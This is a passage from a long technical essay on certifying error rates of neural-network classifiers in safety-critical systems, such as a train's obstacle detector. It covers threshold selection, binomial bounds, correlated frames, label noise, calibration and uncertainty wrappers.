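| 1 | 0.05 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of labelled cases each group needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the total grows much faster because every group needs its own cases. At a limit of 0.1%, each of fifty groups would need 6,905 error-free images instead of 2,995, for a total of about 345,000.

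The margin between the true error rate and the limit has a larger effect. When the true rate rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the margin shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01, and the number of cases needed per group rises thirtyfold. This number grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. For a single group and a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 19,400 accepted images if the true rate is 0.05%, with up to 12 errors allowed, and roughly 600,000 if the true rate is 0.09%. The figure of 2,995 is therefore realistic only for a network whose true error rate is far below the limit.

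Engineers can recover a little coverage by dividing δ unequally, giving a larger share to groups that are close to passing. Priye and colleagues found that this raised average coverage by 0.038 when the planner used the true error rates, and by 0.011 when it used estimates.

Their experiments use limits between 10% and 30%, and even in this range, a stricter limit can block most of a system's actions. An agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-14B could make all of its tool calls under a limit of 30%, 79% under 20%, and 17% under 10%. A content moderation classifier, however, still covered 97% of cases under the 10% limit. These limits are at least a hundred times looser than the 0.1% in the train example.

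### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Designers rarely know the right threshold in advance. They often lower it until the observed error among the accepted cases just meets the limit, then report that limit as the system's error rate. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this shortcut in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. With 200 labelled cases and a limit of 5%, the true error exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. This happens because an observed rate equal to the limit leaves no allowance for chance, and searching through many thresholds favours those where the sample happened to contain few errors.

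When the rules included a valid bound, Zhou and Wang counted no violations in 2,700 simulated runs. But at the 5% limit, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted less than 1% of cases because 200 labelled cases were too few. The number of labelled cases needed also depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and more general, requires ln(1/δ)/(2α²) error-free cases for a limit α. For α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million, five hundred times the exact figure.

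Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, designed an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR) that chooses the threshold and computes the bound together. Its inputs are m labelled cases, a target error and δ.

1. Sort the cases by score.
2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold.
3. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and compute the exact binomial bound with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
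4. If the bound is below the target, continue in the lower half of the scores, to accept more cases. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
5. After k rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by k keeps the probability that any of the k bounds is wrong to at most δ. The algorithm uses the score only to rank cases, and a poor ranking lowers the coverage. If the ranking is very poor, the bound it returns can be far from the target, so the user has to check the bound rather than assume that the search succeeded. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same procedure to decide when to accept a molecular structure that a model has inferred from a mass spectrum.

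Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images for the search and 5,000 for checking. For a target of 1% and δ = 0.001, it chose a threshold with 78% coverage, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions in the second half were wrong. They report a bound of 0.99%, which is lower than their formula gives. The error rate of 0.79% on the 3,911 accepted images in the search half means 31 errors, for which the exact bound is about 1.3% at δ = 0.001, or 1.5% after dividing δ by the 13 rounds. Their proof also wrongly treats each trial threshold as fixed, although every threshold after the first depends on the earlier results. An assessor who finds SGR in a safety case should recompute the bound, preferably on fresh data.

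In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) avoid the gap by listing the candidate thresholds before looking at the data and treating the choice among them as a series of hypothesis tests.

1. Write down a list of thresholds, such as 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.
2. For each one, take as the hypothesis to be refuted that its selective error exceeds the limit α.
3. Compute a p-value: the probability of seeing so few errors among the accepted cases if the true rate were exactly α.
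4. Apply a correction for multiple tests that keeps the chance of even one false certificate at or below δ.
5. Choose freely among the thresholds that pass, for instance the one with the highest coverage.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed sequence testing usually needs fewer labelled cases. The engineers test the thresholds in an order set in advance, typically from strict to lenient, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. A false certificate can arise only if the first unsafe threshold in the order passes its test, which has probability at most δ.

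| How the engineers choose the threshold | Risk allowed per test | Error-free accepted cases for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.05 | 2,995 |
| Fixed sequence | 0.05 | 2,995 |
| SGR with 13 rounds | 0.05/13 | 5,558 |
| Bonferroni over 1,001 thresholds | 0.05/1,001 | 9,900 |

At such low limits, a threshold that accepts fewer than 2,995 images fails even if all of them are correct. The strictest thresholds accept the fewest images, so fixed sequence testing that starts at 0.9999 may stop at once. The engineers need a separate set of data to find a starting threshold that accepts enough images. Priye and colleagues write that the score and the division into groups must also be final before the certification sample arrives.

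Learn then Test is more general than SGR because it can tune several parameters together and limit several error rates at once. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues tune one threshold that decides which images to reject as unfamiliar and another that decides how many candidate answers to return. The method limits both the share of ordinary images rejected and the share of accepted images whose true answer is missing from the candidates returned. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a bound on selective accuracy from the stability of the chosen threshold, meaning how little it moves when the data change slightly.

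### Frames from the same scene

All these formulas count independent cases, and video frames are far from independent. A camera that delivers ten images a second shows almost the same scene in each, so if the network misreads a shadow in one frame it will probably misread it in the next. Researchers in other fields have long dealt with this problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that animals from one farm resemble each other more than animals picked at random, so the effective sample is smaller than the head count. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which deals with students taught in the same seminar group, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

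DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in two cases from the same cluster. Suppose the engineers have 30,000 accepted frames from 300 scenes, with 100 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the same scene. The design effect is then 50.5, so the frames carry about as much information as 30,000 / 50.5 ≈ 594 independent ones. If none of the frames is wrong, the bound is about 0.5%, compared with 0.01% if the engineers had treated the frames as independent.

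Labelling more frames from the same scenes adds little, so extra effort is better put into labelling new scenes. As m grows, the effective sample size of one scene approaches 1/ρ independent frames, which is two here. Matching 2,995 independent frames therefore takes at least 1,498 scenes, however many frames each contains.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the engineers can't estimate it from a test that found no errors. Most values in educational research lie between 0 and 0.2, but they are of little use for judging consecutive video frames. The design effect also describes the variance of an average, so 594 is a rough equivalent and does not give an exact bound. A more cautious method is to count scenes. If none of 300 independently chosen scenes contains an error, then at most 1% of scenes contain one, with 95% confidence. If the scenes are equally long, the share of wrong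 frames can't be higher than the share of scenes with an error. This bound is twice as high as the one from the design effect, but it needs no assumption about the correlation.

### Wrong labels

The engineers can only count errors by comparing predictions with labels, and the people who label images make mistakes, some of which make the network look worse than it is. If one label in a thousand is wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to make about three errors in 2,995 images and will fail the error-free test 95% of the time. The engineers can fix this by having someone re-examine each image where the prediction and the label disagree.

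Mistakes that the network and the labeller share are more dangerous. If both overlook a person in dark clothing at the edge of the track, the test counts the prediction "clear" as correct, and nobody looks at the image again. A wrong prediction either differs from its label or agrees with a label that is itself wrong, so

true selective error ≤ apparent selective error + share of wrong labels among the accepted cases

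More test images reduce only the uncertainty about the apparent error. If up to 0.05% of the labels may be wrong, an error-free test on 2,995 images supports a limit of 0.15%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the engineers have to show an apparent error below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 images. If up to 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, no number of images is enough to support a 0.1% limit.

The share of wrong labels also needs evidence. To show that it is below 0.05%, someone would have to check about 6,000 labels by a more reliable method, such as a laser scan of the track or an inspection on foot, and find no mistake. If each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, their sum is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence. For a limit of 0.001%, fewer than one label in 100,000 could be wrong, and the audit needed to show this would be larger than most test sets.

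A test oracle is the means of judging a program's output. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that cheap computing has made very long tests possible. As sampling error shrinks, doubts about the oracle and the test equipment become the main limit on what a test can show. Tests of image classifiers reach this limit early because the oracle is usually a person looking at a picture.

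### Very low failure rates

Long before neural networks reached safety-critical systems, researchers had argued that testing can't demonstrate the failure rates those systems require. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the case for aircraft software. A program's inputs arrive at random, so its failures do too. If each input causes a failure with probability p and the program processes K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

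P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Butler and Finelli set a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input, p, can then be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so one unit under test would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units in parallel, the wait would still be 114 years. They add that a good estimate needs more than one failure, so the test would have to run even longer.

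Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by considering a program that has never failed. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is one half. Unless the observer already had strong grounds for trusting the program, it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

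Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hasn't. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk, because the new network may fail on images that the old one got right. The earlier error count therefore no longer supports a bound.

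*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* restates the argument for image datasets and makes it harsher. Butler and Finelli assumed that test inputs came from the same source as real ones and found that there would never be enough of them. Most image datasets do not come from a random sample at all. Their creators fill quotas for each class with pictures that are easy to find, and easy-to-find pictures may also be easy to classify. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

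E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where N is the number of images the system could ever meet, n is the size of the test set, σ² is the variance of correctness across all images, and ρ is now the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the network's being right about it. If ρ is 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the result is only as accurate as a random sample of 100. If nothing is known about ρ, the worst-case error does not shrink with n at all for any test set smaller than half the population.

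The worst case reflects what is unknown, and it doesn't show that typical test results are that far off. The example with ρ = 0.1 is also less general than it looks, because a test set that contains only a tiny fraction of all images can't have so large a correlation. But the engineers can't estimate ρ from the test set itself, so collecting a larger set in the same way doesn't assure them that the bias is small. The paper allows an exception when the sample comes from the system's own use, as when a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year and assumes that the next year will be similar. A train operator that records everything on one line is in a comparable position, but a developer who collects railway pictures from the internet is not.

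One reply to the older argument is that it sets no universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even sympathetic readers thought they had claimed a hard limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation each claim requires, so that readers could judge whether it was feasible. Butler and Finelli described a case where testing works. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their target of 10⁻⁹ requires 16 days of testing. At one input an hour, it requires almost 32 years. They warned that such slow systems are rare in real-time control, and that judging whether each answer is correct can take much longer than producing it. An image classifier can process recorded pictures far faster than real time, so labelling them is the main constraint.

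Engineers could also combine several detectors that each need to be only moderately reliable. If two detectors fail independently and each misses one case in 10,000, both miss the same case once in 100 million, and testing each one separately is practical. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates how such correlated failures affect the testing of automated cars. To get the full reduction in testing, the correlation between the detectors' failures must be about as small as the failure probability of a single detector. Even when the correlation is weak, two detectors need about 37 billion test frames in the best scenario, and three need about 5 billion. The paper treats only the last figure as remotely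 feasible, and calls the choices behind it problematic.

Another reply is to look for evidence that a program contains no faults. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice and formal proof support a "probability of perfection" better than they support any particular failure rate. This may work for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, but it is little help for an image classifier that everyone expects to make some errors.

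According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety integrity level, while another part concedes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that a later British reactor design called for 10⁻⁹. At 95% confidence, this stricter requirement raises the number of failure-free test demands needed from 30 million to 3 billion. Littlewood and Strigini want the safety case to state how little the tests can show, so that the authorities can decide openly whether to accept the remaining risk, set a less demanding target for the first years of operation, or keep the system out of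 service. They disagree both with engineers who conclude that numbers have no place in software certification and with those who think regulators are right to accept good practice in place of a demonstrated rate.

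## Whether counting errors above the threshold makes calibration unnecessary

An engineer who counts errors among accepted images uses the confidence score only to check whether it reached the threshold. Whether the score was 0.9992 or 0.9998 makes no difference to the bound. One possible objection to the calibration premise is therefore that the labelled images needed to check it would give the error rate without assuming calibration.

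The arithmetic supports the objection. At a fixed threshold, the argument requires only that the mean score of the accepted images does not exceed their accuracy. Engineers can compute the mean score without labels, but they need labels to measure the accuracy. If the mean score is 0.9997, they have to show a selective error of at most 0.03%, which takes 9,985 error-free accepted images at 95% confidence. Showing directly that the selective error is at most 0.1% takes 2,995, so checking calibration takes more than three times as many labels as testing the claim itself. Once the check succeeds, the calibration premise is unnecessary, because the same images have already shown an error rate below 1 − t.

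Counting also works when the scores are badly calibrated. If the designers square every score, 0.999 becomes about 0.998. If they also square the threshold, the train accepts the same images and makes the same errors, although the original and squared scores can't both be calibrated. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states the guarantee of the SGR threshold search for any score whose larger values indicate more reliable predictions, so the score need not lie between 0 and 1.

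Earlier work has also bounded errors instead of estimating probabilities. In *Bounding the Probability of Error for High Precision Recognition*, Kae, Huang and Learned-Miller (2009) wanted a list of words that a character-recognition program had certainly read correctly. For most documents, every threshold on the program's own score admitted too many errors or left too few words. They explain how a model can be wrong at a score near 1. Suppose it gives an image a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under class A and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁵ under class B. If both classes are equally common, the probability of A given the image is 99.3%. A 1% error that changes the first exponent to −1010 would instead give B 99.3%.

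Kae and colleagues instead accepted a word only if it was in the dictionary, no other dictionary word differed from it by one letter, and similar-looking characters in the document had mostly been read the same way. On ten documents they accepted about 6% of the words and made no errors. They aimed for fewer than one error in a million, but that figure depends on assumptions about printing noise that some of their documents violated.

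### The score as a fault detector

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term diagnostic coverage for the share of faults that a mechanism detects while a system is running. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose applying this measure to neural networks, with a low score as the signal that a fault has occurred. They argue that the exact value of the score has no safety meaning of its own because a fault is either present or absent.

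They also doubt that anyone can validate the score, because running the network again on the same image gives the same answer. This doubt applies to single images, not to averages over many images. But even if a test showed that the score was calibrated on average, engineers who only want to detect faults wouldn't need it.

The procedure that Aravantinos and Schlicht consider most promising has three steps.

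1. List the faults that matter for the safety requirements, such as "pedestrian missed" or "car mistaken for a pedestrian".
2. Set a threshold suited to these faults.
3. Run the network on a test set and count how many faults the threshold catches and how many it lets through.

If e is the network's error rate over all images and D is the diagnostic coverage, then

remaining error rate = e × (1 − D)

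The train accepts 80,000 of the 100,000 camera images and gets 80 of those wrong. If the network is wrong on 2,000 of the 100,000, the threshold catches the other 1,920 errors, so D is 96%. The remaining error rate is then 2% × 4% = 0.08%, the same as a direct count of 80 errors in 100,000 images.

Diagnostic coverage is misleading without the error rate. Suppose retraining removes 1,000 errors, all of which the threshold was already catching. D then falls from 96% to 92%, even though the train acts on the same 80 wrong predictions as before. However, measuring diagnostic coverage for a single kind of fault can expose problems that are not visible in a pooled error rate. A detector that calls every image "clear" has a diagnostic coverage of zero for missed obstacles, even if its selective error is low.

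Getting this information requires many labelled images. To show with 95% confidence that D is at least 99%, the engineers need 299 faults, all of them caught. At an error rate of 2%, finding that many faults takes about 15,000 labelled images. These must include images below the threshold, which the engineers could ignore if they bounded the selective error directly. Showing the same for one kind of fault, such as missed pedestrians, would take far more images unless the engineers staged the scenes.

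*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) extends the count from faults to amounts of hazard. It splits the hazard of an unmonitored network into a "safety gain", which the monitor removes, and a "residual hazard", which remains. If every error counts equally, diagnostic coverage is the safety gain divided by the sum of the two. This residual hazard is a share of cases, not a rate per hour. The paper also defines an availability cost, which measures how much useful operation the monitor prevents.

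*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a camera system that helps aircraft land. Without monitors, the network made errors on about 20% of the images. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Reducing the error rate from 20% to 0.1% would require a diagnostic coverage of 99.5%.

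### Requirements that limit errors

In templates written at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a confidence threshold such as 0.999 cannot be a safety requirement, because the same number can mean different things for different networks and different ways of computing the score. They would instead set a maximum for the remaining error rate and a minimum for the share of cases the system acts on correctly. The developers would then look for a threshold that meets both limits, and repeat the search every time they retrain the network.

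The evidence behind this advice comes from Henne and colleagues, who compared five ways of computing a score:

- the ordinary softmax score;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and averages the outputs;
- deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks;
- learned confidence, which adds an output that estimates how far to trust the prediction;
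- evidential deep learning, which replaces the softmax with a distribution over possible class probabilities.

They used three image datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs. For each method, they raised the threshold from 0 towards 1 and plotted the share of all images that were accepted and classified correctly against the share that were accepted and classified incorrectly.

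On CIFAR-10, the remaining error rate fell from almost 12% to 2% when the share of predictions that were both correct and accepted was allowed to fall to 75%. At that point, coverage is 77%, selective error is about 2.6% and diagnostic coverage is about 83%. The system rejects roughly 13 correct decisions in every hundred cases to avoid 10 wrong ones. On the digits, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss, but Henne and colleagues warn that differences there often amount to only a few images.

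Learned confidence and evidential deep learning were poorly calibrated because they gave low scores to many correct predictions, but they still separated correct from incorrect predictions well. Learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10, behind deep ensembles. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.7 for learned confidence separates correct and incorrect predictions about as well as 0.9 does for deep ensembles. Requiring 0.9 for both would send the system using learned confidence to its fallback on many images it had classified correctly.

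The results establish that a poorly calibrated score can separate errors well, but not that calibration and separation are unrelated. Deep ensembles were the best at both, and the softmax score of a larger network was worse at both than that of a smaller one. The comparison is also uneven, because learned confidence ran on the larger network while most of the results for the other methods came from the smaller one. The results provide less evidence about whether any score can reach the error rates a safety case requires. On the traffic signs, some methods got the remaining error rate below 0.1% while acting correctly on more than 80% of the images, but Bloomfield and colleagues still thought this needed significant improvement.

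### Setting a threshold without calibration

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) generalized the objection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They argue that if a system only separates higher scores from lower ones, the scores have to rank the cases well but need not be calibrated. Engineers can use a labelled validation set to find the threshold that rejects 20% of cases, or the one that leaves at most 5% errors, and then apply it in operation.

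Research on recalibration mostly supports the view that counting errors above the threshold makes calibration unnecessary. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far a classifier falls short of an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. A strictly increasing adjustment of the scores can't reduce this gap, because the system still accepts the same cases at any given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Deep ensembles, which reorder the cases, reduced the gap the most.

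Some calibration methods even make the ranking worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that many popular calibration methods either don't help tell correct predictions from wrong ones or make them harder to tell apart. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extended the finding to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) partly disagrees, arguing that suitable calibration techniques can help detect errors in certain tasks.

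Histogram binning makes calibration testable by reducing the score to a few values, but this also makes it a poor choice for setting thresholds. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it because all cases in a bin become tied, and the choice among them is then effectively random. Designers can avoid this conflict by applying the threshold to the original score and using the binned value only where they need a probability.

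However, calibration and ranking are independent only when calibration is averaged over all cases. Rabanser and Papernot explain that a model calibrated within a rich enough family of groups can predict its own errors well, which leaves little ranking error. Calibration that strong would improve the choice of cases, but establishing it takes far more labels than counting errors above one threshold.

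Ranking can also fail when rounding creates ties. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers round very high softmax scores to exactly 1. In a large image network tested on CIFAR-10, this affected about 82% of the scores at the usual 32-bit precision. A stricter threshold cannot separate the tied images. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision nearly eliminated the problem.

Jaeger and colleagues ran SGR on CIFAR-100 with a target selective error of 15% to show that a threshold can provide a guarantee without calibration. They used scores from ConfidNet, an additional network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. On ordinary test images, the error exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. They contrast this result with an ECE of 0.11 and ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from that ECE.

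They then corrupted the test images with increasing intensity, and the guarantees began to fail. How soon this happened depended on δ, the accepted risk of a wrong bound. A stricter δ gives a more cautious threshold, which leaves some room for mild corruption. But δ accounts only for sampling error, so nobody can use it to calculate how much corruption the system will tolerate.

Later tests found the same weakness and a second one. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and ran SGR on 16 of them, with δ = 0.001. With lenient targets, the errors stayed far below the limit. The strictest target was a tenth of the error from always guessing the most common class. At that target, the best methods averaged about a third of the permitted error, and the worst averaged almost three times the permitted error. These failures occurred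 on ordinary test data. One likely reason is that SGR returns a threshold even when its search has not met the target.

The benchmark also tested the image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels, which a good selection rule should reject. No method rejected all of them on every dataset. The best method, an ensemble, still accepted 22% of them on average.

To separate the effect of changed conditions from any fault in the bounds, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with different error rates and score distributions. They set thresholds with an exact binomial bound, allowing the error rate to exceed its limit in at most 10% of trials. When they mixed all six groups into both the calibration and the test data, it did so in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the error rate exceeded limits of 5%, 10% and 20% in 11%, 27% and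 30% of trials, respectively.

The same pattern appeared with a detector of AI-generated images. At a limit of 20%, the threshold failed in every run where the three hardest image generators were all missing from the calibration data, and in none where at most one was missing. In the simulation, using the strictest of the thresholds computed separately for each group reduced failures at the 10% limit to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

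Changed conditions affect calibration too, so none of this supports the calibration premise. Rabanser and Papernot found that as images became more corrupted, predictions with high scores were wrong more often. A score calibrated on clear images can be as misleading in fog as an error rate counted on clear images.

### Where the value of the score still matters

Jaeger and colleagues accept that some uses require calibration, for instance when a person reads the score. If the train stops and shows a remote operator a score of 0.6, the operator will probably read it as a probability. Counting errors above 0.999 doesn't show whether 0.6 is accurate as a probability, so the objection doesn't make calibration unnecessary for this use. But this use is part of the fallback design and doesn't affect the bound on accepted errors.

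Calibration could also help when the consequences of an error vary. Suppose a collision at full speed is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and a collision at walking pace is 100 times as bad. The train should proceed if the probability of an obstacle, multiplied by this ratio, is below 1. If the scores for "clear" predictions are calibrated, the ratios directly give thresholds of 0.9999 at full speed and 0.99 at walking pace.

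For two speeds, engineers could count the errors at each threshold instead. With ten speed ranges and an error limit of 0.1% in each, they would need 5,296 error-free accepted images per range for an overall confidence level of 95%. If the consequences vary continuously with speed, braking distance and the number of people nearby, a short list of thresholds is not enough, and a formula based on the score is very useful.

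But pooled calibration doesn't justify the formula, since motion blur might make scores too high at full speed and too low at walking pace. The score would have to be calibrated at each speed, and checking this again requires labelled images from each one. Calibration therefore remains useful for choosing the thresholds, but the evidence that the resulting decisions are safe still comes from counting errors. The research on ranking doesn't settle whether calibration is necessary either, since Rabanser and Papernot treat all errors as equally bad and leave errors of unequal severity to future work.

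Calibration matters more when risks are added up over many decisions. The expected number of errors in a day is the sum of 1 − S over all accepted images, even if the errors are correlated. This sum reflects changes in the mix of scores, which a single error rate does not. Suppose accepted images are wrong 0.08% of the time in a lower score band and 0.02% in an upper one. On the test line, 20% of accepted images fall in the lower band, so the selective error is 0.032%. On another line the share is 70%, and the expected error rises to 0.062%. The engineers can calculate this without any labels from the second line, provided that the error rate within each band stays the same.

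The calculation reweights the scores, so it needs the correct error rate in each band, not just the average above t. The engineers find these rates by counting. A table of counted error rates by band is itself a calibrated score with a few values, so the objection and the reply differ little here. The engineers still need enough labelled images in every band.

Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest that uncertainty estimates could also help a "voter", a mechanism that chooses between contradictory results from two components. If one detector uses learned confidence and the other a deep ensemble, a score of 0.7 from the first may be as trustworthy as 0.9 from the second, and a voter that compares the raw scores will tend to favour the ensemble. Calibration puts both scores on a common scale, which may improve the voter's choices, but the engineers can measure the combined system's error rate by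 counting its wrong outputs, as they would for a single detector.

Calibration looks most attractive when labels are scarce, because counting errors directly then shows very little. Zhou and Wang consider a case with 200 labelled examples, a 10% risk of a wrong bound, and a correction for trying every observed score as a threshold. They calculate that even a 10% error limit then requires 73 accepted cases with no errors, and a 5% limit requires 149. For weak detectors of machine faults, the valid rules rejected almost every case at error limits of up to 20%.

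Fitting a calibration curve can give a much lower error estimate than counting errors above the threshold. Suppose the engineers have 500 labelled images, only 60 of which reach the threshold, and all 60 predictions are correct. The exact upper bound on the selective error is 4.9%. A smooth curve fitted to all 500 images might give an error rate of 0.05% above the threshold, about a hundred times lower, but almost all of that difference comes from the curve's assumed shape in the region with the fewest labels. Earlier networks with larger test sets could provide evidence for that shape, but retraining can change what a given score means, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the threshold set again after each retraining.

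A safer way to save labels is to use the scores to choose which images to label. The engineers can sample accepted images with lower scores more often, because they expect more errors among them, and weight each sampled image by one divided by its chance of selection. As long as every accepted image has some chance of selection, the estimated error rate is correct on average even if the scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise, so the engineers would have to label more images to reach the same bound.

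## Error bounds computed for each operating situation

A single count of errors over all accepted images gives one error rate for every kind of weather. If the network is much worse in rain, that rate is too high for dry days and too low for wet ones. Engineers can instead count errors separately for each operating situation and compute an error bound from each count. The system then looks up the bound for its current situation, uses it in place of the network's own score, and acts only if the bound is below a limit.

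### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced a method of this kind in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. Kläs and others at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany later tested it on several tasks. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong.

1. Engineers list the conditions that could affect the network, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each one in operation. For rain this could be a rain sensor or a second network that recognises rain in the image.
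2. They run the network on labelled images and record the conditions and whether each output was correct.
3. An algorithm fits a decision tree to these records. Each branching point asks about one condition, and the algorithm picks the questions that best separate correct outputs from wrong ones. The leaves at the ends of the branches group cases with similar error rates.
4. On separate labelled data that represent the intended use, the engineers count the cases and the errors in each leaf and compute an upper confidence bound, with the same binomial formula as for a single threshold.
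5. In operation, the measured conditions lead to one leaf, and the wrapper outputs that leaf's bound.

Step 4 needs separate data because a tree, like a threshold, can fit chance patterns in the data used to choose it. The tree gives only one bound per leaf, so engineers can check every bound by counting. A railway expert can also read the tree's questions about weather and lighting and may notice an implausible branch. However, an image with a confusing shadow on a dry day gets the same bound as an ordinary dry-day image unless one of the listed conditions captures the shadow.

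The leaf bounds hold only within the scope that the test data represent. A second part of the wrapper therefore estimates the probability that the current input lies outside that scope, for instance from the vehicle's GPS position. The two parts combine through the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities:

P(correct) = P(in scope) × P(correct | in scope) + P(out of scope) × P(correct | out of scope)

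Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst and set the last probability to zero. If o is the largest plausible probability of being out of scope and u is the leaf's bound, then

P(wrong) ≤ 1 − (1 − o) × (1 − u)

With o = 0.5% and u = 0.63%, the result is 1.13%, almost exactly their sum. To support a limit of 0.1%, the engineers therefore have to show that o is below 0.1% before counting any of the network's errors.

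*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, illustrates the rule with a network that reads German traffic signs. The network reports a 50 km/h limit three times, and the wrapper attaches an error bound to each report at a confidence level of 99.99%. The bound is 0.2% on a dry day in Mannheim, 1.7% in rain at the same place, and 100% for a vehicle in New York, because that position is out of scope.

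A position on a map shows clearly whether the system is within its scope, but this isn't clear for an unfamiliar kind of scene. Fraunhofer IESE has proposed judging scope with statistical distance measures, which compare the data arriving in operation with reference data. However, the combining rule requires a probability, and a distance isn't one. In the tests on traffic signs and blood cells described below, the researchers left out the scope estimate and used only data from within the scope.

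### How finely to split the cases

Suppose the engineers test the network on 2,000 held-out images, 1,000 taken in dry weather and 1,000 in rain, and it is wrong on 2 of the dry images and 40 of the wet ones. They then split the dry leaf further by the angle of the sun into five leaves of 200 images each, and both errors fall into the same leaf.

| Leaf | Cases | Errors | 95% upper confidence bound |
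|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2,000 | 42 | 2.7% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 40 | 5.2% |
| Dry | 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% |
| Dry, each of four sun angles | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Dry, the remaining sun angle | 200 | 2 | 3.1% |

If the limit is 1%, the train can't run at all under the pooled bound. After the split by rain, it can run on dry days, when the network really is better. After the second split, it again can't run, because all five new bounds are higher than 0.63%. Even the four leaves with no errors have too few cases to support a lower figure. A split is worthwhile when the difference in error rates is larger than the precision lost by dividing the sample.

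More leaves also mean more chances for a bound to be too low. With 100 leaves at a confidence level of 95%, up to five bounds will be too low on average. The Fraunhofer tests use levels between 99% and 99.99%, which reduces this risk but loosens each bound. At 99.99%, the bound is 4.5% even with 200 error-free cases.

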